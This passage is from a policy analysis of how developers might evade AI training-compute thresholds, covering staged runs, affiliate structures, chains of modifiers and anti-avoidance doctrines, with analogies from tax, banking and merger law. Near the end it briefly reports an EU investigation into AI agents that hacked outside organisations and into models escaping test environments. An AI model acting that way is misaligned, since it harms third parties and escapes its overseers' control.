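Late compliance would cost roughly the original $6 million, so the law also needs a substantial fine. Canon and Toshiba together paid $5 million in fines on a deal worth about $6 billion, less than 0.1% of its value. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. A legislature could reserve such fines for developers that knowingly concealed the connection between their runs, and require only compliance from the rest.

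### Evidence of purpose in a training run

A regulator should not need to prove why a developer split training into separate runs if those runs share weights, because the EU and California already show how to count them together. Purpose matters when runs are connected in a way the counting rule misses, or when a law counts each run separately.

The best evidence would be a planning document that gives the threshold as the reason for dividing the work. A document that only mentions the threshold proves less, since any competent lawyer would tell a developer where it is. Witnesses can help too. In 40% of the structuring files that TIGTA checked, investigators had used interviews with bank employees, such as a teller who remembered a customer taking back some cash on hearing that the amount required a report. A cloud company's sales staff might remember a customer who halved an order after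 asking about the threshold.

An abrupt stop just below the threshold is weaker evidence of evasion than it seems. If a developer stops at 9.8×10^25 operations and never continues, its model really is below the threshold, just as a buyer who stops acquiring shares in time really does stay below the filing threshold. The stop becomes suspicious when the developer later resumes from the same weights. Technical records can then help show whether the developer intended a longer run. Developers often plan how the size of the adjustments to the model's parameters will shrink over a run, so if the adjustments were still large at the stop, the developer had probably planned to continue. But it may have stopped because its hardware lease ended or a test revealed a fault, and some developers use schedules that leave the length of the run open.

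The regulator could also look for divisions that have no technical benefit. This would help in Case B, where three companies with a common owner combine their weights. Models trained separately usually combine well only if they have the same design and starting point, so the companies would almost certainly have had to agree on the plan before training. If none of the three models was useful by itself, the arrangement would look much like Beazer's partnership.

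Staged training by one developer is different, because it is so common. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer in 20 is trying to avoid the threshold. All of those train in stages, but so do 90% of the others. A regulator who learns that a developer trains in stages should put the probability of avoidance at

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 5.5%,

barely above the original 5%. Now suppose that 60% of the avoiders, but only 2% of the others, pause just below the threshold and later continue. The probability for a developer that does this is

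(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 61%.

That would justify an investigation, but it would still be wrong about two developers in five. The regulator should respond to the pattern by asking for an explanation, a step the IRS usually left until after it had taken the money.

Distillation is harder still, since the developer in Case C can say, usually truthfully, that it trained a small student because small models are cheaper to run. Even an email admitting that the threshold was a factor would not settle this, because the regulator would still have to decide what the arrangement was in substance. In Case A it is one large model, but in Case C the student's own training really is below the threshold. As with Nvidia's licence, the developer has obtained much of what it wanted in a way the law does not count, so the remedy is to change the counting rule.

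A purpose test does not help in Case D, where the two companies have no common plan, or in Case E, where nobody has divided anything.

### Sole, main or one of the main purposes

Most developers that divide their training will have more than one reason. The structuring offence and Rule 801.90 both refer to "the purpose" without specifying how important that purpose must be. Drafters in other fields, especially tax, have been more specific. Their rules may require avoidance to be the sole purpose, the main purpose, or one of the main purposes.

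The table applies these standards to a developer that avoids $6 million in duties by dividing its work at a cost of $1 million. The size of each benefit is used as a rough measure of how much it mattered to the developer. The last column shows what the developer would have done without the threshold.

| Technical benefit of dividing | Sole purpose | Main purpose | One of the main purposes | Would have divided anyway |
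|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Met | Met | Met | No |
| $0.5 million | Not met | Met | Met | No |
| $2 million | Not met | Met | Met | Yes |
| $8 million | Not met | Not met | Met | Yes |
| $100 million | Not met | Not met | Not met | Yes |

A sole-purpose standard is nearly useless, because almost any division of a training run has some technical benefit, if only an extra chance to test the model. In the second row, a technical benefit of $500,000 is enough to excuse a developer that would never have spent $1 million to get it.

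The main-purpose standard covers both developers that divided their work because of the law, as well as the one in the third row, which would have done so anyway. In the example, extending the rule to "one of the main purposes" adds only another developer that would have divided its work anyway, because dividing is cheap. If dividing cost more, the extension could also add a developer that divided its work because of the law. Suppose training through three separate companies costs $8 million, has technical benefits worth $7 million and avoids $6 million in duties. The technical benefits are the larger motive, so the main-purpose standard is not met. Yet they do not cover the cost, so the developer would not have used three companies without the threshold.

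If E is the technical benefit, C the cost of the duties and D the cost of dividing, the threshold made the difference when

E < D < E + C.

No regulator could measure these amounts exactly, but the inequality suggests a workable form for the rule. The rule could apply when avoidance was one of the main purposes, unless the developer shows that it would have divided the work in the same way without the threshold. The developer, unlike the regulator, has the budgets and test results needed to show this. This test is close to the FTC's, because a developer with a technical benefit that justifies the division by itself would have reason to divide the work even without the threshold.

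The broad standard would be dangerous in a criminal law. Putting the burden of proof on the accused would make it worse, because many of the shopkeepers in the audit could not have produced records of why they went to the bank on a particular day. The standard is more acceptable when the usual consequence is that a developer must comply with duties meant for models of that size. Even then, before imposing a fine, the regulator should have to consider the developer's explanation and give written reasons for rejecting it.

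## When several companies count as one: affiliates, groups and outside modifiers

It is difficult to prove why a company divided its work, and the two companies in Case D had no common purpose. A legislature can avoid this problem by deciding in advance whose activity to add together. The narrowest test adds up the activity of companies under common ownership or control. A contract test also counts work that an outsider does on a company's behalf. The widest test covers anyone who acts together toward a shared goal, even without a common owner or a written contract.

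### Control: affiliates in the swap market

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. A company that deals in swaps in the United States must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) unless the sums on which the payments are calculated total $8 billion or less over the past 12 months. Under the CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018), a company must count the dealing of its unregistered affiliates as well as its own. If three unregistered sister companies each deal in $3 billion of swaps, each has a total of $9 billion, so dividing the business does not keep them under the limit.

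If one sister company registers, its swaps drop out of the count, and the other two, with $6 billion each, stay exempt. CFTC staff have also let some US banks with foreign owners leave their foreign affiliates' dealing out of the count. A compute rule with the same exception would let a developer keep part of a training run out of the count by moving it to a sister company abroad.

### How foreign banks moved assets out of the count

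A control test can also fail because it counts only some of the legal forms a business can take. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for large banks. Under the Fed's rule, foreign banks with at least $50 billion of US assets, not counting assets held in their branches, had to put their US subsidiaries under a single holding company by 1 July 2016. The holding company had to meet American capital requirements and pass stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession.

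A subsidiary is a separate company, while a branch is an office of the foreign bank itself. Branch assets did not count toward the $50 billion threshold, and the rules for branches were lighter. A bank with $60 billion in subsidiaries and $60 billion in branches could move $15 billion from the subsidiaries to the branches. It would then have $45 billion in subsidiaries and avoid the holding company requirement, while keeping the same $120 billion in the country.

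Some banks did get below the threshold. *The new US intermediate holding companies* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements, tracked 17 banks that the Federal Reserve had listed in 2014 as possibly affected. It found that five ended up with too few subsidiary assets to need a holding company. One of them, Royal Bank of Scotland, had already promised its main owner, the British Treasury, that it would shrink. Société Générale is a clearer example, since it still had more than $50 billion in June 2015 and was below the threshold by the end of the year.

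Banks that could not get below the threshold moved assets too. BIS compared banks that had to create a holding company with foreign banks that already had one and so faced little change.

| Measure | Banks with new holding companies | Banks that already had one |
|---|---|---|
| Holding-company assets, third quarter of 2016 to third quarter of 2017 | Fell by about $100 billion, or 10% | Unchanged at $1.3 trillion |
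| US branch assets, end of 2015 to September 2017 | Rose 16% | Rose 6% |

If the first group's branches had grown only 6%, they would have held $58 billion less. BIS cautioned that the comparison group did more ordinary banking and less trading, so the two groups might have diverged anyway.

Two Federal Reserve economists tested this more closely. Paligorova and Temesvary (2021), in *Foreign banks' asset reallocation in response to the introduction of the Intermediate*, used regulatory reports from 14 banks between late 2014 and early 2018. They calculated

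effect = (change at newly affected banks) − (change at the comparison banks).

Branch assets rose about 27% more at the newly affected banks, and assets outside branches fell about 20% more, though the estimate for assets outside branches is less certain. Branches' share of US assets rose by about 10 percentage points. The two groups had followed similar trends until the end of 2015, which makes it less likely that differences in their business explain the result. The result also held when the economists excluded the two banks that had escaped the rule by shrinking.

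That last check matters for anyone drafting a threshold. Most of these banks stayed above $50 billion but still had a reason to move assets, because a smaller holding company needs less capital. *Branching out*, an article on the shift, reports that Credit Suisse's branch assets rose from $38.5 billion to nearly $100 billion in the year to early 2018.

The Federal Reserve's 2019 rules also measure a foreign bank's combined US assets, including those in its branches. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Categorization of banking organizations*, a foreign bank with at least $100 billion in assets worldwide and $100 billion in the United States must determine its regulatory category. The bank in the example has $120 billion in US assets however it divides them, so moving assets to a branch no longer takes it below the US threshold.

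The change closed only part of the gap. The duty to form a holding company still depends on having $50 billion of assets outside branches, according to the regulation on CustomsMobile. The Paypers' *US Federal Reserve eases liquidity rules for foreign banks* reported that the Federal Reserve also based the holding company's liquidity requirements (how much ready cash it must keep) on that company's own risks, not those of the combined US business. A bank could therefore still reduce its duties by moving assets to a branch. An AI law that counted a whole group's computation but scaled the duties to each subsidiary's share would leave developers with the same incentive.

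### Contract: work on another's behalf

A developer can also hire a company it does not own. The European Commission's guidelines count work that others do "on behalf of" the provider, but it can be unclear who is working for whom. For example, many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the provider or the customer has modified the model.

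This could change the result in Case D. If the second company had trained the model through the first company's interface, the addition might count toward the first company's total. With the figures divided by ten for the EU's threshold, that total would be 1.15×10^25, and the first company would have to notify the Commission.

A contract can also determine which company is responsible for meeting the duties. If a developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product sold there anyway, the Commission treats the second company as the provider. This ensures that some company is responsible, but it may be one that knows little about how the model was trained.

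Case D as it stands has no such contract. An open licence lets the second company use the weights but doesn't require that company to work for the first.

### Acting together: groups of shareholders

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of an American public company's shares must disclose it, so that the company and other investors know someone may be seeking control. Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act treats investors who act as a group as one person. If three funds each hold 2% and agree to vote together, the group holds 6% and must report it. Such a group can form without a written agreement, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Group Formation Risks for Institutional Investors* (2026) explains.

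A group is hard to distinguish from several people who happen to do the same thing. Tevlin, in *The Conscious Parallelism of Wolf Packs*, describes loosely associated hedge funds that pursue parallel strategies against one company, and finds the case law ambiguous on whether they form a group. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on group formation but dropped it in October 2023 and issued guidance instead, according to Shearman's *SEC Accelerates Schedule 13D/G Filing Deadlines and Issues Guidance* (2023). Under the guidance, a group can exist without an express agreement, but similar conduct alone does not prove that a group exists.

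That leaves a lot of room for doubt. In July 2026 the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research group whose members include finance executives, asked the SEC to go back to requiring an agreement before it treats investors as a group. Its *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026) gives the example of a mutual fund manager and an activist investor who discuss a company, separately decide that they like it, and both buy shares. The fund manager can't be sure that the SEC won't treat them as a group, so he or she may choose to listen and say nothing. The letter gives no figures for how much discussion has stopped, but the incentive to stay quiet is plausible.

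In November the SEC's staff clarified that investors do not form a group merely by jointly negotiating the terms of a share sale, if each decides independently whether to take part and they owe each other no duties over the shares. The clarification is in guidance from the SEC (2017) that its staff update from time to time.

AI researchers also exchange ideas, publish methods and build on the same open models. If a compute law treated such contact as acting together, laboratories would have a reason to stop talking to each other about safety as well as training. The test for acting together should therefore require an agreement to produce a particular model. Companies that agreed to train parts of one model would count as a group, but companies that used the same published method would not.

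### Case B: three companies with one owner

The three companies in Case B merge their model weights, so the EU guidelines count all the computation used to produce the merged model, no matter who owns the companies. If they work as a consortium, its coordinator will usually be responsible for the duties.

California's SB 53 is less clear, because it adds affiliates' revenue but has no equivalent provision for their compute. A regulator's best argument would be that the common owner is itself the developer. If the owner chose the design, paid for the hardware and planned the merger, it arguably "used" all 1.2×10^26 operations through its subsidiaries. The law refers to a "person" who has trained a frontier model, and its definitions do not require that person to operate the chips directly. The argument would be much weaker if the owner were only a passive investor.

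California could settle the matter by counting the operations that a developer and its affiliates used to train the same model. The count has to be limited to one model because computation spent on unrelated models does not add up to a larger one. The CFTC can add together all of a group's swaps because every swap increases the amount of dealing.

Even with that change, the companies could rearrange their ownership. If the law defined control as holding at least half of a company, three developers could make sure that no one held that much, as the partnership in the Beazer case did to avoid a merger filing. A group test would cover them. Proving an agreement would be easier than it is with shareholders, because models that merge well have usually been planned together. The law could hold all three developers responsible until they named one to carry out the duties.

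A regulator also needs to know who owns each company. The US Treasury had expected 32 million businesses to report their owners, but after narrowing the rule it expected reports from only about 11,600 foreign firms, according to Real Estate Roundtable's *Treasury Removes Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The Treasury made that change permanent in August 2026, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026). An AI regulator could not rely on those records and would have to ask developers directly, which is practical because so few companies train models of this size.

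### Case D: one outside modifier

None of the three tests connects the companies in Case D, whose only link is the model weights. They have no common owner, neither works for the other, and they have never agreed on anything.

The added compute is 28% of the original model's, below the EU's one-third test. California may count the whole 1.15×10^26 operations toward the model, although neither company has itself used that much. The modified model can therefore be above the threshold in both places without anyone owing the duties.

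The one-third test may be easier to avoid than it looks. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. Suppose the second company also used 10^25 operations to generate training data. Including them would raise its contribution to 3.5×10^25, or 39% of the original model's training compute. If the narrow definition also applies to the modification, the contribution stays at 28%, below one third.

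*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports leaving out even more, by excluding "open resources" from a developer's count. If that includes open weights, the second company's total would be only 2.5×10^25. The exclusion would spare a small company from reconstructing someone else's training compute, but it would also create a new way to divide a model. One subsidiary could publish its weights, and a sister company could download them and continue training. Any exclusion for open models should therefore not apply between affiliates or members of the same group.

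### A chain of modifiers

The gap widens when several companies modify the model in turn. Suppose three unconnected companies each add 30% to the total computation of the model they receive. After n modifications, the total is

9×10^25 × 1.3^n.

| Modifier | Operations added | Total afterwards | Addition as a share of the model received | Addition as a share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
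| First | 2.70×10^25 | 1.17×10^26 | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 3.51×10^25 | 1.52×10^26 | 30% | 39% |
| Third | 4.56×10^25 | 1.98×10^26 | 30% | 51% |

The final model took about 1.98×10^26 operations, nearly twice the threshold. If the one-third test compares each company's addition with the model it received, none of the three is a provider. The guidelines refer to "the original model" and do not discuss chains of modifications, so the Commission could instead compare every addition with the first model, which would make the second and third companies providers. But three companies could still avoid that version of the test by each adding 2.7×10^25 operations, which is 30% of the first model's total, and the final model would still take 1.71×10^26.

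Such chains are probably rare for now, since the Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold and describes its test as mainly a preparation for larger ones in future. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the three additions would need hardware costing about $19 million, $25 million and $32 million, which well-funded start-ups could afford but hobbyists could not.

### Who should owe the duties

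The original developer knows its model best, but it cannot control what others do with the weights. The Commission concedes that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. If the first company became responsible for the final 1.98×10^26 model, its duties would grow because of work it might never hear about, and it would have good reason not to publish weights. It can reasonably publish its total so that each later company can work out its own.

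Sharing the duties among all four companies would be worse. They would have to coordinate tests and safeguards with businesses they do not know, and each could blame another for a failure.

The company that releases each modified version above the threshold is the best candidate for responsibility. It holds the new weights, can test them, and can decide not to release them. In the chain, the first modifier would be responsible for the model at 1.17×10^26 operations, the second for the version at 1.52×10^26, and the third for the last version. California could achieve this by counting the computation used to produce a developer's starting weights toward that developer's total.

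By itself, this rule would be far too broad, because a student who added 10^20 operations to the final model would owe the same duties as a large laboratory. The law needs a minimum addition, and a fixed amount works better than a percentage. A one-third limit grows with the model, so each exempt company can add more than the last. If the fixed minimum were 5×10^24 operations, which would need about $3.5 million of hardware, getting from 9×10^25 to 1.98×10^26 would take 22 exempt companies instead of three. The addition in Case D is five times that minimum, so the second company would owe the duties.

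This has two drawbacks. A modifier could spend several million dollars on training and then face a safety assessment designed for a company many times its size. The law could reduce the burden by letting the modifier rely on the original developer's tests where they are still valid, much as EU law already limits some of a modifier's paperwork to its own changes. The minimum would also miss cheap methods that greatly improve a model, such as UL2R. A regulator would have to examine what models improved this way can do.

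### Thresholds on the company instead of the model

The law has to divide duties among modifiers only because the threshold applies to models. Congress could apply it to companies instead. It was still weighing several proposals in August, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

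Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model is the wrong unit to regulate because its boundaries and sources of capability keep changing. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, was almost certainly below SB 1047's compute threshold, yet it could beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. They also argue that some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or run dozens of small models together as a powerful system. They expect the list of frontier companies, and their spending, to change more slowly than the models do.

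The proposal works well for three of the test cases, A, C and E. If the developers in these cases each spent $2 billion a year on research, all three would be covered, whether they trained in stages, built a teacher and a student, or found a more efficient method. They would gain nothing by dividing the work between models or by keeping a model just under 10^26 operations. Disclosure would also be simpler, because a company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and nobody would have to decide when an update became a new model.

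But coverage then depends on what counts as one company. Suppose the owner in Case B spends $2.4 billion through three subsidiaries, $800 million in each. The sample wording does not mention affiliates, so it would cover none of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's conclusion refers to "related entities acting in concert", so they presumably want to include such groups, but the definition would have to include them explicitly.

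Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate the objection that a company could split its spending among several entities, and answer that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. In company law, a court can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for a company they have abused. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, and labour law can treat businesses with shared management and operations as one employer. Banking regulators use tests of common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that evasion would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

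The foreign banks give good reason to doubt that this is enough. There were few of them too, and the Federal Reserve could see their assets move in quarterly reports. They still moved assets into branches, because the rule didn't count those. A regulator who can see an arrangement still needs a legal basis for counting it. Piercing the veil would also require a separate lawsuit, with an uncertain outcome, over each corporate structure. A definition that adds affiliates' spending from the start, as the CFTC adds their swaps, would be quicker and more predictable. It should also cover companies that agree to develop a model together, and put a value on computing that a partner supplies in exchange for shares, since a developer might not record that as spending.

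A spending threshold does little in Case D. Hardware for the full 1.15×10^26 operations would cost about $80 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, so both companies could spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be too narrow if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this problem.

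They also consider combining the two kinds of threshold. If a law applied only to companies above both thresholds, as Anthropic's proposed framework does, a company could escape by staying below either one, and the start-ups in Case D would be exempt however large their model became. If the law applied to companies above either one, a company would have to stay below both to escape. That would cover large developers with efficient models and small companies that build on someone else's weights, but also every start-up that could afford its own run of 10^26 operations.

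## General anti-avoidance clauses and powers to regulate below the threshold

An affiliate test or a spending threshold works only against arrangements that its drafter foresaw. Legislatures can address the rest with a general anti-avoidance clause or a designation power. A general anti-avoidance clause lets a court or regulator disregard an arrangement that follows the words of a law but defeats its purpose. A designation power lets a regulator impose the law's duties on a named company or model below the threshold, regardless of why it falls below.

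### Joining the steps in American tax law

American courts sometimes tax formally separate transactions as if they were one. This is called the step transaction doctrine, and courts have three tests for applying it. The binding commitment test requires that the taxpayer was already legally bound to take the later steps when it took the first. The end result test requires only that the taxpayer intended all the steps from the outset as parts of one plan. The interdependence test is met if the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones.

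In Penrod v. Commissioner (1987), the owners of several McDonald's restaurants in Florida exchanged their companies for McDonald's shares and sold most of those shares within a year. The exchange was tax-free only if they had meant to keep a stake in the business. The Tax Court applied all three tests and found that the owners had not planned the sale when they made the exchange, so it treated the exchange and the sale as separate transactions despite the short gap.

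Suppose a compute law counted each training run separately and a court applied these tests to Cases A and B.

| Test | Case A: three runs by one developer | Case B: three companies merge their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Met only if the developer had already contracted to carry out the later runs | Met if the companies had signed an agreement to merge before training |
| End result | Met if the developer planned all three runs from the start | Met if the owner planned the merger from the start |
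| Interdependence | Probably not met, because each run leaves a working model | Met if none of the three models was useful by itself |

The binding commitment test is the most predictable but also the easiest to evade, since a developer can leave its third run formally undecided. In Case A, counting the computation behind the weights works better than any of the tests and does not depend on what anyone planned.

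American courts can also disregard a transaction that has no economic substance. In Gregory v. Helvering (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell shares held by a company she owned. To avoid the tax on a dividend, she set up a second company, moved the shares into it, and dissolved it within a week. Each step matched the statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation, but the Supreme Court held that no real reorganisation had taken place.

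Congress put the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010. A transaction now has economic substance only if, apart from income tax, it both meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position and serves a substantial purpose of the taxpayer. If it fails this test, the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts, and good faith is no defence.

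A similar test for training compute would depend on whether dividing the training made a technical difference. If the developer in Case A used the same machines, data and settings throughout, three runs would differ from one mainly in how they were recorded. Distillation would pass easily, because the student in Case C is smaller and cheaper to run than its teacher.

### Abuse of law in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out its own test for abuse in Emsland-Stärke (2000). A German company had exported potato starch products to Switzerland and claimed the refunds that the European Community paid on farm exports. The goods then went straight back to Germany, unaltered and on the same transport. The Court held that a national court could find an abuse if the company had met the formal conditions without achieving the purpose of the rules (the objective element) and had intended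 to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially (the subjective element).

In Halifax (2006), the Court applied the same reasoning to value added tax. The British bank Halifax could normally recover less than 5% of the tax on its building costs, because most banking services are exempt. When it wanted to build call centres, it passed the construction work through subsidiaries so that the group could recover all the tax. The Court held that such a scheme is abusive if the tax advantage is contrary to the purpose of the law and objective evidence shows that the essential aim was to gain that advantage. The authorities should then tax the group as if the abusive transactions had not taken place.

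The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, enacted in 2013, has a wider motive test but a harder second stage. A tax advantage need only be one of the arrangement's main purposes, but the arrangement must also be one that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Under this test, which lawyers call double reasonableness, the taxpayer wins if a reasonable person could think the arrangement reasonable, even if the judge does not. The tax authority must also obtain an opinion from an independent panel before using the rule. The panel's first opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme that rewarded employees in gold.

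The British test would protect the developer in Case C almost completely. The statute treats following established practice that the tax authority has accepted as a sign of acceptable conduct. The European Commission's guidelines expressly exclude a teacher model's training compute, so a reasonable person could almost certainly defend a developer that relied on them. Halifax would give the Commission a little more room to challenge the developer, but the Commission would still have to argue that its own published exclusion defeats the purpose of the law.

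### The Digital Markets Act's ban on splitting

The closest digital precedent is Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates "gatekeepers", large platforms on which other businesses depend. The act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion of annual turnover in the EU or a market value of at least €75 billion, and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Conditions on duration and location also apply. Article 13 forbids companies from dividing a service "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to circumvent these thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company as a gatekeeper if it does so.

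No published decision seems to rest on this ban. In 2023 Apple claimed that Safari was three browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version had enough users to meet the threshold. The Commission decided that Safari was a single service because people used it for the same purpose on every device, and pointed out that Apple's own advertising presented it as the same browser. It therefore did not need to use the ban or prove that Apple had divided anything to escape the law.

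This suggests that a good definition of the regulated unit prevents most evasion and that a clause like Article 13 is a backup. The clause would still be worth copying into a compute law. Its list of means is broad enough to cover both the technical division in Case A and the corporate division in Case B. It would not help with Case D, where neither company divided anything to circumvent a threshold.

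### The case for and against open clauses

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is when someone works out what the law requires. A legislature does that work in advance for a rule, while citizens and courts do it case by case for a standard. If m is the extra cost of writing the rule, n the number of times the question comes up, and s the extra cost of answering it each time under a standard, the rule is cheaper when

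n × s > m.

Suppose a detailed rule costs $5 million more to write than a standard, but a developer spends an extra $200,000 on advice each time a question comes up under the standard. The rule is cheaper if the question comes up more than 25 times. Whether to count an earlier run from the same weights comes up in nearly every large training programme, so it is worth writing a rule for that, while a standard is enough for an unusual joint venture that appears twice in a decade.

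David Weisbach, a tax scholar, explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why this calculation is incomplete. Taxpayers look for rare transactions that the rules treat wrongly and copy them until they are common. A legislature that relies on rules alone must therefore keep adding rules for transactions that hardly anyone would otherwise have made. An open clause lets it keep the rules short, because taxpayers who find a gap can no longer be sure they can use it.

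The main objection is the loss of predictability, which also affects people who are not avoiding anything. Suppose being caught would cost a developer $6 million in duties and a $10 million fine, and there is a 5% chance that the regulator will mistake an innocent training method for avoidance. Using the method then has an expected cost of

0.05 × $16 million = $0.8 million.

If the method's technical benefit is only $500,000, the developer will give it up, and the public gains nothing. Standards usually become more predictable as courts decide cases, but there are so few frontier developers that an anti-avoidance clause for AI might produce only a handful of judgments before the technology changes. These developers can, however, afford good lawyers and ask the regulator for advance rulings, which a shopkeeper depositing cash cannot easily do.

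Open clauses are weakest where the penalty is criminal, because people are entitled to know in advance what the law will punish. The Court of Justice respected this limit in both its abuse cases, holding that a penalty would need a clear and unambiguous legal basis but that taking back an undeserved refund or tax deduction is not a penalty. If the same principle applied to the AI Act, the Commission could probably make a developer meet the duties it had avoided but could not fine it for an arrangement that the Act did not clearly cover.

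An open clause without a fine would deter little, for the same reason that merely ignoring a division deters little. A legislature could solve much of this problem with a two-stage process. The regulator would first declare that an arrangement counts as one model and impose the duties. It could then fine the developer only for ignoring that declaration or repeating the arrangement, when nobody could claim that the law was unclear. A developer could still try each new method once without being fined, though the published decision would warn everyone else.

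### Why none of this reaches Case E

The developer in Case E trained one model in a single run of 5×10^25 operations, and it performs as well as models above 10^26. Each anti-avoidance doctrine replaces a misleading form with what really happened, which here is still a run of 5×10^25 operations. There are no separate steps to join, and the run has substance. The objective half of the European test is arguably met, because the threshold has failed to identify a highly capable model, but the subjective half is not, because the developer created nothing artificially.

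Stretching the doctrines to cover efficiency would also be unwise. A clause that reached Case E would have to treat a better algorithm as abuse, and a developer could never be sure how much improvement was allowed. Regulating this model requires a different legal basis, either a designation power or a trigger that measures something other than compute.

### The American stability council and MetLife

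After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act automatically applied stricter supervision to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. An insurer of the same size was not covered because it was not a bank. Congress therefore created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mainly of the heads of the financial regulators. If a non-bank company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability, the council can place it under the Federal Reserve's supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary.

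Congress also wrote a separate clause against avoidance, which lets the council bring a company's financial activities under supervision if the company has organised itself to evade the law. Another clause, which lawyers nicknamed "Hotel California", prevented large banks that took government capital during the crisis from escaping supervision just by giving up their status as banks.

The council designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled its designation for two main reasons. The council had said in its own guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered what would follow. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then abandoned the appeal in 2018.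 By the end of that year, the council had released the other three companies, including GE Capital, which had first sold most of its businesses.

The court faulted how the council had used its power and did not deny that Congress could grant it. An AI regulator could avoid both mistakes by following its published criteria and explaining why the benefits justify the burden. Neither requirement is settled even in finance, since the council added both to its guidance in 2019 and removed them in 2023.

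Delay is a more serious problem for AI. The council told MetLife that it had reached the final stage of review in July 2013 and designated it in December 2014, 17 months later. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the gain over 17 months is

6^(17/12) ≈ 12.7.

By then a developer could match the model in Case E with about 4×10^24 operations. The regulator would have completed its case against one model while many others were reaching the same level. The Commission acted faster under the Digital Markets Act. In April 2024, after an investigation of about eight months, it designated Apple's operating system for iPads, even though the system had too few end users to meet the thresholds. The system had 11 times the required number of business users, and its number of end users was close to the threshold and increasing. Even in eight months,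 though, efficiency could improve more than threefold.

### Designation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven things to consider: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered users. Under the annex, the Commission presumes high reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model.

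The duties start later for a designated model than for one classified in the ordinary way. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that should have notified the Commission of a model and did not is liable from the moment the model qualified. If the Commission instead designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the provider's duties start only when it learns of the decision. The model in Case E took 5×10^24 operations, after dividing the figures by ten for the EU's threshold, so the act does not presume that it qualifies. Its developer could not be certain how the Commission would weigh the seven criteria, so it is fair that the duties start only with the decision. But the model may be on the market for months without the extra safeguards.

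After six months the provider may ask the Commission to reconsider, if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. One such reason could be that more advanced models have since appeared. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of capability, so a model that qualified in January might no longer qualify in December, even though it was just as able to help someone do harm.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model in this way yet. It has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), but that law regulates the service and counts its users. The AI Act's first enforcement test also concerns a different issue. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over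 AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the act covers models that escape a testing environment.

### Illumina and the need for an express power

The European Commission's review of Illumina's purchase of Grail shows the risk of regulating below a threshold without clear authority. Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company, agreed in 2020 to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal fell below the merger thresholds of the EU and every member state. But Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation allows member states to refer some smaller deals to the Commission. The Commission had long discouraged referrals from countries that could not review a deal under their own law. In 2021 it changed this policy and accepted a referral from France. It later prohibited the merger and fined Illumina €432 million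 for completing it without waiting for approval.

In Illumina v Commission (2024), the Court of Justice held that the Commission never had the power to review the deal. Article 22 was mainly meant for countries that had no merger control of their own. Companies rely on thresholds to find out quickly and with certainty whether they must notify a merger and to whom, and the Commission's reading would have left them unsure. The Court said that if the thresholds missed important deals, it was for the legislature to change them. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine.

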